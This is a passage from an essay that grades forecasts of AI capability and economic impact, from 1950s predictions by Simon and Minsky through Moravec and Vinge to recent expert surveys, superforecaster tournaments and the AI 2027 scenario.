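|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
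| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) |

Even if AI outperforms people at most work, the median economist surveyed expects growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, which would double output in 20 years. The American economy grew slightly faster than that from 1951 to 1973. The survey did not cover the 2030s directly, but if growth changed steadily between the two periods it did cover, the median forecast would stay below 4% throughout that decade.

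Forecasters disagreed widely, which the averages do not show. When Karger and colleagues combined all the economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario in the late 2040s, the 90th percentile for growth was 8.4%. For AI experts it was 10%, the highest figure the analysis allowed, and some experts predicted growth well above that. Because of this limit, the combined results cannot show how likely participants thought 30% growth was. Even the extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists falls outside the range the analysis allowed.

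Economists most often justified their low forecasts by saying that AI would spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers had done. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Karger and colleagues found that participants disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Better evidence about AI's abilities would therefore leave much of the dispute unresolved.

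These forecasts deserve some weight, but the economists had little relevant experience, since nobody has seen an economy in which machines can do most human work. Only 69 economists remained in the final sample, and they were younger and more often European than those the institute had invited, although the results account for this. The survey also ended months before METR's study of Anthropic.

An older survey that Davidson discusses had a different weakness, which was that it didn't mention advanced AI. Every expert in it thought average growth in income per person would probably stay below 5% a year until 2100. Karger and colleagues described advanced AI in detail, and most of their participants still did not expect anything close to explosive growth.

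The participants expected larger changes in working life. In early 2026, 62% of American adults were working or looking for work. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects this share to fall to 55% by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall, or about ten million lost jobs, to AI and most of the rest to an ageing population. Economists also expect care and service jobs to grow from less than half of the labour force to 57%, which fits the idea that people will move into work that machines do badly.

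Faster growth might not make most people richer. Karger and colleagues cite a model by the economist Anton Korinek in which AI raises productivity by more than 18% a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute the gains. At that rate, a country could pass the additive thousand-year test in about four years while people who live on wages became poorer.

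## Forecasts of thinking machines from the 1950s to the 2000s

People who doubt that AI will soon transform the economy can point to a long record of failed predictions. In the 1950s, researchers began predicting dates for human-level AI, and many of those dates have passed without it.

### Four predictions for 1967

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell were pioneers of AI who had helped to write a program that found proofs of mathematical theorems. On 14 November 1957, Simon spoke at a banquet in Pittsburgh for specialists in operations research, which uses mathematics to help organisations make decisions. Simon and Newell (1958) published the talk as *Heuristic Problem Solving*, and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of it. Simon made four predictions for the next ten years:

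| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| A computer would "be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition" | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | A program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996 |
| A computer would "write music that will be accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value" | Hard to date, because Simon did not say which critics or how many |
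| "Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs", or of statements about programs | Has not happened |

According to Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, mathematicians had failed for sixty years to solve the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra. For anyone who doubts that the conjecture was important enough to count, another example is the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge proved with Claude's help in November 2026.

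The chess and theorem predictions took about 40 years to come true instead of ten. If the forecast of a century of change in a decade slipped by the same proportion, that change would take until the 2060s.

### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's most quoted forecast is that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016) found it in a text from 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980, when machines were still far from being able to do all human work.

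The rest of the passage has aged much better. Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which they had the greatest advantage over machines, even if machines could do everything. He listed manual work in rough surroundings, operating earth-moving equipment, and face-to-face services. Jones and Tonetti's recent examples of lasting human work, such as rewiring an old building and comforting a patient with dementia, would fit on his list.

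Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is about 30 years, that deadline passed in the late 1990s. I. J. Good, who proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before the end of the twentieth century, but none was.

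An even bolder forecast appeared in *Life* magazine in November 1970. The journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, and genius-level machines a few months later. Darrach reported that other researchers expected it to take longer, often 15 years, but agreed that such a machine could "roll up centuries of growth in science, education and the arts". That prediction is very close to the present claim about a century of change in a decade. Both deadlines passed without such a machine.

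It would be unfair to count the quotation against Minsky, because he denied it at once and later said that Darrach had made it up. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot featured in the article, said that many of its quotations were imaginary or badly out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and suggested that the robot could explore the Moon for months, although it could barely travel down a straight corridor. Minsky recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that AI might take "from four to four hundred years". However, the earliest evidence Muehlhauser found for this view dates from 1981, and Minsky undoubtedly made the 1967 forecast.

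Famous quotations also make the field look more optimistic than it was. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% correctly expected it to take more than 50.

### Small successes and slow computers

When Simon spoke, one program could tell the letter O from A, another played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and a few could play chess at a basic level. Simon warned that successful examples were still very few, but he treated them as the start of rapid progress towards machines that could handle any problem people could.

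Critics later called this the "first-step fallacy", the assumption that a working simple system is the first step towards a fully intelligent one. But many problems grow much faster than they appear to. A chess player usually has about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead (counting both players' moves) means considering 35^4, or about 1.5 million, sequences. Looking eight moves ahead means considering 35^8, or more than two trillion. A method that solves a small puzzle can therefore need over a million times as much computing for a puzzle only twice as long.

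Many researchers also mistakenly believed that great chess playing contained the essence of human thought, so a machine that mastered chess would be intelligent. Deep Blue won by examining 200 million positions a second, but it could only play chess, and its builders said it had no intelligence.

Early researchers also greatly underestimated how much computing power they needed. In 1961, Minsky considered it possible but doubtful that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person "in fairly broad areas". A smartphone from 2015 is about 2.9 million times as fast as that machine.

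By the mid-1970s most researchers had become more careful. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mainly about expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. Some were profitable, including one that helped configure computer orders and was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. During this boom, experienced researchers publicly warned against exaggeration and coined the term "AI winter" for the collapse they feared. A later search found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

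### Moravec's dates

Moravec reached his dates by estimating how much computing the brain does and when computers would match it. In the 1970s he was trying to make a robot vehicle steer by camera, and its program needed several minutes to process each picture. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978) concluded that researchers' machines were 100,000 to a million times too slow. Moravec thought the gap could close in about ten years, making human-level machines possible "perhaps by the next decade".

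That forecast failed too. Computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers switched to cheaper machines as funding tightened and more groups entered the field. The typical AI program ran at about one MIPS (a million instructions per second) in both 1960 and 1990.

By 1998 Moravec had a more careful estimate:

1. The retina at the back of the eye detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
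2. A computer needs roughly 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

The table shows how his answers changed. The middle row comes from his own account, *Robot Predictions Evolution*.

| Year of forecast | Computing needed to match the brain | When it would be affordable |
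|---|---|---|
| 1978 | About 1 million MIPS | Within about ten years, for $1 million |
| 1988 | 10 million MIPS | 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
| 1998 | 100 million MIPS | Before 2030, in a home computer |

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose about tenfold each decade, but his forecast date hardly moved after 1988. The forecast he made in the 1990s now looks very good. Katja Grace (2015) found that computing prices were close to his curve 17 years later, at about $3 for a billion calculations a second, compared with the $1 or so that the curve implied. At the hardware prices Erdil and Besiroglu used in 2023, matching his estimate for the brain, 10^14 instructions a second, would cost about $1,500, although a calculation on an AI chip is not quite the same as an instruction on an ordinary computer.

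Moravec was also right about much of how AI would develop. He expected programs to learn more and more of their content from examples instead of from programmers. Very large computers would do the training, and companies would then copy the results into huge numbers of smaller machines, which is roughly how they produce AI models today. He expected machines to master theorem proving well before movement and hand-eye coordination. But he also ranked social interaction among the hardest skills, and AI learned to hold a conversation long before robots could tidy a house.

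Cheap hardware did not by itself produce human-level AI, and Moravec did not always expect it to do so immediately. He wrote in "Rise of the Robots," an article in *Scientific American*, that robots with this much computing power would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. That year has not yet come, and on present trends this may well happen sooner.

### Vinge's window

Vernor Vinge, whose idea of a singularity Clark borrowed for his Bangkok lecture, presented it at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In the resulting essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within 30 years. A critic had complained that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge also gave a range of dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

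At a symposium in March 1993, Vernor Vinge predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. By March 2023 nobody had built such an intelligence, though the methods behind today's models already existed. Vinge also said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and that wider window has four years left. He was right to exclude the years before 2005, which Good and Minsky had not done.

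Vinge relied on the same hardware trends as Moravec but expected the software to take longer, with "lots of false starts and experimentation". He said that if his forecast failed, computers would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of more complex ones. Grace's figures show that computing kept getting cheaper long after that.

Whether Vinge is right depends on AI research over the next few years. He defined the singularity as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which would then drive progress itself. By that definition it has not happened, regardless of what Clark calls the present, because METR found that AI at Anthropic still depends on people for the most important work. Vinge's forecast covered a 25-year window, which makes it much easier to get right than a forecast of a single date.

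Vinge thought that superhuman AI would probably bring, within the next century, developments that people had expected to take a million years, if they happened at all. That is far more than a thousand years of change, but over about a hundred years instead of ten. Even if superhuman AI arrives by 2030, this forecast of its effects will take far longer to check.

### What the sceptics got wrong

In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube published one of the first books against AI. He argued that translation requires intuition and that computers cannot have it. He also seemed to argue that machines could not learn, though he admitted that some programs already learned to play checkers. Computers now translate most major languages well enough for everyday use, and nearly all modern AI depends on learning.

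Taube and the philosopher John Lucas also appealed to Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Lucas argued that people can see the truth of such statements and a machine following the rules cannot, so no machine can equal a mind. But nobody has shown that people can do this reliably, and people are often inconsistent. Machines have nonetheless made important discoveries in mathematics, the subject where the argument should have mattered most.

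The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was a more serious critic. In 1965 he wrote that no chess program could play even at amateur level, and two years later he lost to one called Mac Hack. The story became a favourite among AI researchers, but Dreyfus had been describing the programs of the time, not claiming that computers would never play well. He contributed to the misunderstanding by often writing that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the methods of the 1960s.

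Muehlhauser found Dreyfus's criticisms of those methods largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes them among the five predictions it studies in detail. Dreyfus's report was one of the best forecasts of its time as a judgement on AI in 1965, but it failed as a claim about the permanent limits of computers, a reading encouraged by the title of his 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*.

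Some of the confident pessimism was about hardware. In the mid-1970s, according to Moravec, experienced engineers warned that chips could hardly get any smaller because their parts were barely larger than the wavelength of the light used to make them. Manufacturers switched to shorter wavelengths, and progress sped up. In 1996, major newspapers and scientific magazines again worried that this progress might end within a decade.

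Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, avoided both kinds of mistake. In the early 1960s he thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, and he expected nothing spectacular from artificial neural networks for a decade or two. But he suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a system in which many components perform each function together, and that designing one might take "very penetrating insights". Today's neural networks work much like this, although they run on fairly conventional chips.

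### Ninety-five forecasts and a misread column

Choosing famous examples can make forecasters look better or worse than they were. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Stuart Armstrong reduced each to a single year.

Expert forecasts often differed by 50 years or more. Of the 62 forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) predicted human-level AI in 16 to 25 years, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert forecasts (39%). A date in that range is close enough to make a forecaster's work seem important but far enough off that it might not embarrass them during their career. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 forecasts they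 could test fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

They concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, but the comparison rested on a mistake. As Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained, they had apparently misread a spreadsheet column. It recorded whether a forecast relied on expert authority, not whether the forecaster was an expert. Several people, including Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were therefore in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding was wrong, and Armstrong sorted the forecasters again by their work:

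| Group | Forecast AI in 10–25 years | Forecast AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers trying to build AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

After the correction, forecasters still favored dates one or two decades ahead, but the groups now differed considerably from each other. People who had chosen to work on AGI expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did. That could be because they knew more about it, or because optimists are more likely to choose such work.

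AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how the group further corrected the collection by removing duplicates, survey results and forecasts that were not really about general AI, and by adding some that were missing, which left 65. All six forecasts from before 1980 put AI within 30 years. If they had followed the same pattern as later forecasts, the chance of this would have been less than 2%, so the founders of the field do seem to have been unusually optimistic. The collection is narrow, since Muehlhauser found that about 70% of it came from early AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists and a single series of interviews.

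Armstrong and Sotala had also argued that recent forecasts were probably as bad as earlier ones, because the 15 that had already failed looked so much like the rest. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out a flaw in this reasoning. The forecasts that have failed by a given date are always the ones that predicted the earliest arrival of AI. If three people in 1990 had forecast AI in 10, 20 and 30 years, only the first two forecasts could have failed by 2012, however good or bad the third was.

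The same bias affects any assessment made in December 2026. Every date for human-level AI that has passed was too early, but forecasts that are too late cannot be proved wrong until the machines exist. Armstrong put the median date in the collection at 2030, both before and after the corrections, so the typical forecast cannot yet be judged. Claims of impossibility have done no better than the early dates, because machines now do most of the things sceptics said they never would. This history is a good reason to distrust precise dates, but it does little to show that AI must take longer than people now expect.

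## How forecasts about AI made since 2016 have turned out

Since 2016, researchers have collected many forecasts about AI with a precise question, a date and a probability, which makes them much easier to grade than Simon's banquet speech. Most are about what AI will be able to do, and fewer about its effects on work or the economy.

### What AI researchers expected

In 2016 Katja Grace and her colleagues asked people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences about the future of AI, mainly when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 people replied, about a fifth of those invited. Grace repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, with 2,778 researchers taking part in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart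 and colleagues, 2024) compares the three sets of answers.

| Survey | 10% chance of machines doing every task | 50% chance of machines doing every task | 50% chance of machines doing every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date researchers gave for a 50% chance hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in just over a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Some researchers may have been growing less optimistic before that. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a group who answered in both 2016 and 2019 moved their date from 2062 to 2076, although the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

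The forecast dates are a poor guide because they depend heavily on how the question is worded. Researchers expected machines to be able to do every occupation about 70 years after they could do every task, although a machine that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. In 2023, respondents asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50% gave answers equivalent to a 50% chance in 17 years, while the answers of those asked for the chance by particular years were equivalent to 34. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift between surveys. The shift is better evidence than the dates because Grace used the same mixture of wordings each time.

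Researchers' views on what would happen next were much more stable. In all three surveys, the typical researcher gave about even odds to the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technology advance more than ten times faster within five years, which is close to the claim of a century in a decade. But when Grace and colleagues asked how likely a dramatic acceleration was after machines surpassed people at every task, the median answer was only 20% within two years and 80% within 30 years.

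The surveys also covered narrower tasks, and some of those forecasts can now be graded. In 2016, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of succeeding at each task by the date below.

| Task | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | A program beat leading professionals in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Researchers still placed this in the future in 2023 |
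| Write a school essay that earns high grades | 2026 | Chatbots could do this by 2023 |
| Drive a truck better than people | 2027 | People still drive nearly all trucks |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | Achieved by 2026, judging by AI's much harder results |
| Routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2059 | Largely achieved by autumn 2026 |

The largest errors were in mathematics. In 2023 researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, over 1,000 researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected this in about 2054. AI solved one Millennium problem, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, and Alpöge and Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, two months later. The second proof might not strictly count, because Alpöge guided Claude and the 2023 question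 required AI to work without further human input. Even so, the forecasts now look more than 20 years too late.

Researchers also misjudged the order in which AI would gain abilities. In 2023 they expected a robot to be able to wire a new house ten years before AI solved a problem of this kind. Computing and mathematics was the most common category among the jobs they thought machines would take over last.

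In the most recent expert forecast, from spring 2026, a panel of experts and superforecasters put the median date for AGI at 2050, as Lee reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026). Under the panel's strict definition, AI would have to outperform the top tenth of specialists at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of a person. The investor Nathan Benaich predicted in October, in his *State of AI Report*, that AGI would arrive in 2027, but he did not define it. Lee asks how anyone could grade such a prediction a year later. By Benaich's own count, two of his ten predictions for the previous year came true, five partly came true and three failed.

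### A 2.3% chance of a gold medal

Superforecasters made larger errors about AI than researchers did. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists tried to change one another's minds about dangers such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. They also answered short-range questions, so the institute could check whether people with extreme long-term views predicted the near future well. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that were settled first. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

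| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Best score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The superforecasters' odds implied at most a 2.3% chance that all four results would occur, because four events together cannot be more likely than the least likely of them. If the results had been independent, the implied chance would have been about 1 in 32,000. They were not independent, because one unexpectedly large improvement in AI models could have caused them all.

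Between 2021 and 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt compared forecasts of AI test scores with the results. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), progress on tests such as MATH was far faster than most forecasters thought likely, and superforecasters underestimated it the most. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the public forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated.

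Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual in either group would have done better either by assuming that nothing would change or by extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events or things that change slowly, for which these simple rules work well. Habits that work well on those questions could easily lead a forecaster to underestimate AI.

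The tournament's results don't help in choosing between long-range forecasts, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and how dangerous they thought AI or other threats would be by 2100.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2024, people who followed AI closely had become much better at predicting AI's test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* graded 421 people's forecasts for 2025. AI Digest ran the survey and recruited them mainly through its monthly newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030.

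| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer-security contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

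The forecasts for mathematics and software were close, though the software forecast was slightly too high. Forecasters were most wrong about how the world would respond to AI. Customers spent almost twice as much on it as predicted, and the public worried about it much less than predicted. OpenAI also raised its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which the median forecaster had given only a 30% chance.

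AI then progressed faster than forecasters expected again. Todd joined an expert panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel was less optimistic. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most of the panel also expected AI to be able to do three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but it reached that level in April.

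Todd blames two mistakes for his forecasts being too low. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he set many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also treated equal gains in percentage points as equal amounts of progress. A low score often grows by doubling, so going from 2% to 4% can take as long as going from 10% to 20%. A forecast that adds two points each time will soon be far too low.

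### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year forecast of the next five years. He did not work in the AI industry then. The most advanced public language models at the time could write fluent paragraphs but made absurd mistakes, such as saying that a foot has two eyes.

Several of the essay's predictions were remarkably good. In the introduction to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues note that he expected models to reason step by step in writing and to give better answers when they used more computing on each question. He also expected training runs costing $100 million and sweeping American controls on exports of AI chips. Bregman (2026) adds in *Yes, you should panic about AI* that Kokotajlo foresaw hundreds of millions of people regularly talking to chatbots by 2026, and AI agents that browse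 the web and carry out tasks.

Kokotajlo and colleagues also say that the essay "got many things wrong", without listing them. One error was expecting AI to take until 2025 to match expert players of Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and betray one another. Meta's program Cicero was close to that level in November 2022. More importantly, Kokotajlo wrongly expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to be so effective that the internet would split into rival ideological territories. AI has produced plenty of propaganda, but nothing on that scale has happened.

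Kokotajlo was mostly right about the technology, though sometimes too cautious, but he expected it to reshape public life much too soon. One essay is a small sample, and people remember this one because it did well. Many others wrote about AI's future in 2021, and the most accurate of many forecasts will look impressive even if luck played a part. Still, the essay made many separate predictions, and so many came true that luck is a less convincing explanation.

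### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, of which Kokotajlo is the lead author, is harder to grade because the dates of its most dramatic events have not arrived. In the scenario, AI takes over all the programming at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. At publication in April 2025, the authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for this, but their median dates were somewhat later. If AI does not become superintelligent in 2027, that alone will not show that their forecast was unreasonable.

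In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, published a first check of it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the speed of real events with the speed in the scenario. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, the leading AI company reaches $500 billion about two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so its valuation rose at roughly a third of the predicted pace.

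OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. In July, with more data, they raised this estimate to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%.

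These percentages depend on how the measures are combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped similar predictions and averaged the groups, which gave figures between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, using METR's study of Anthropic, that AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. *AI 2027* places that speedup about five months later, in spring 2027, so reality was "5 months ahead" of the scenario on this one measure.

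Both claims can be true. The earlier grades compare how far AI had come since April 2025, using test scores, revenue, computing power and other measures. The November figure compares how much AI was speeding up research at one company at one moment. AI's total progress can be behind the scenario even if AI is speeding up research more than the scenario predicted. Bregman overgeneralizes from the November figure when he writes that the whole world is five months ahead of the scenario.

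The November figure is also much less certain than the grades. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged AI's contribution to research to be behind schedule. By November the same quantity was ahead of schedule, but that estimate was based on a single study with a wide range of error. If Tadepalli is right that extra computers explain more than half of Anthropic's acceleration, most or all of the five-month lead disappears.

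The group's expected dates have also moved a great deal. The table gives median dates for the "automated coder" milestone, when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. The April dates come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
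| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In November the update's authors all moved their forecasts for a harder milestone, a "superhuman AI researcher", to 2027. They defined this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all mental work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

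Lifland and colleagues say METR's result surprised them. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an acceleration by November. It was reasonable to change the forecast, but the surprise shows that the model was badly wrong about the quantity that matters most to the new dates. Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder had already moved about two years earlier in eight months, so the next few studies could easily move the group's dates again.

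Lifland and Kokotajlo grade their own forecasts, choosing which predictions to count, how to weigh them and when a vague sentence has come true. However, they publish their decisions on the measurable predictions in a spreadsheet, and the first result they announced was that progress had been slower than they predicted. Their qualitative grades deserve more suspicion. They judge most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule, but phrases such as AI agents "beginning to transform their professions" leave a lot of room for interpretation.

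### The sceptics' record

Some of AI's best-known critics have done far worse. According to Bregman, the engineer Dan Luu checked 26 predictions by Ed Zitron, a writer who regards the AI boom as a bubble, and found that 25 were wrong. In 2024 Zitron called generative AI a dead-end technology that had already peaked. In 2025 he wrote that Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the company's chief executive deserved to be fired. About a year later, Gemini had more than 750 million users.

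Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of today's methods, made a similar mistake about mathematics when he called a July 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, "pure fantasy". Schmidt was one of the few people who foresaw this year's advances, and AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026.

Bregman generalizes from cases like Zitron's, dividing experts into those who call AI a hoax and keep being wrong, and those who say insane-sounding things about it and keep being right. This division leaves out most sceptics. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, accept that AI is improving quickly but expect society to adapt slowly. Their record is harder to grade because they have made few predictions with short deadlines, but nothing so far clearly contradicts them on the speed of social change.

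More moderate sceptics whose forecasts researchers have graded did as well as believers. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task only after 2030 were slightly more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who correctly predict next year's test scores can still be wrong about the effects of that progress.

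Believers have also made some poor predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent claims, had settled five by September. Only the forecast of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The four failures were:

- Geoffrey Hinton's prediction in 2016 that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021;
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025;
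- Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025;
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The site chooses the loudest claims, so one in five is not a typical success rate, and some of these forecasts may have been early rather than wrong. Anthropic's programming agent, for example, was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, weeks after Altman's deadline. Hinton's prediction was much further off, because hospitals still employ radiologists five years after the date he gave.

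### Capability came early and its effects came late

Forecasters have more often underestimated than overestimated what AI could do, especially in mathematics. But robots learned to fold laundry later than researchers expected, and Musk's forecast failed completely. AI has exceeded forecasts mostly in mental work that people do on computers, particularly where a program can check the answer.

Predictions of large social effects have mostly been too fast. Two of the oldest are a good test, because their authors had no reason to exaggerate in order to sell AI models:

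| Date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI will make radiologists obsolete by 2021 (Hinton) | Radiologists still have jobs |
| 2017 | Self-driving technology "might replace millions of driving jobs over the coming decade" (Grace and colleagues) | Nothing close to this with a few months left |

The second forecast was worded with "might", so it is not strictly wrong. Self-driving cars work in some cities, but a company with a safe car must still build a fleet, get permission to use it and persuade people to ride in it. Radiologists do much more than read scans. In both cases the forecasters treated one technical ability as nearly the whole job.

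The pattern is weaker among people who did not make bold claims. According to Todd, most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Some of their forecasts of adoption were too low. Most of the expert panel predicted that people would use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* predicted a rate of only $38 billion for the leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

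Revenue can beat every forecast while the economy hardly changes, because the American economy produces more than $30 trillion a year. Even if all of that $100 billion had come from American customers, it would equal only about a third of 1% of GDP. Revenue also measures what customers pay, and an office that subscribes to an AI model may not yet produce more than before.

Forecasters have also overestimated how quickly other technologies would spread. In the persuasion tournament, specialists' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The specialists also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram, but it cost $7.50. These technologies already worked, but the forecasters misjudged how quickly companies could build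 them cheaply and on a large scale.

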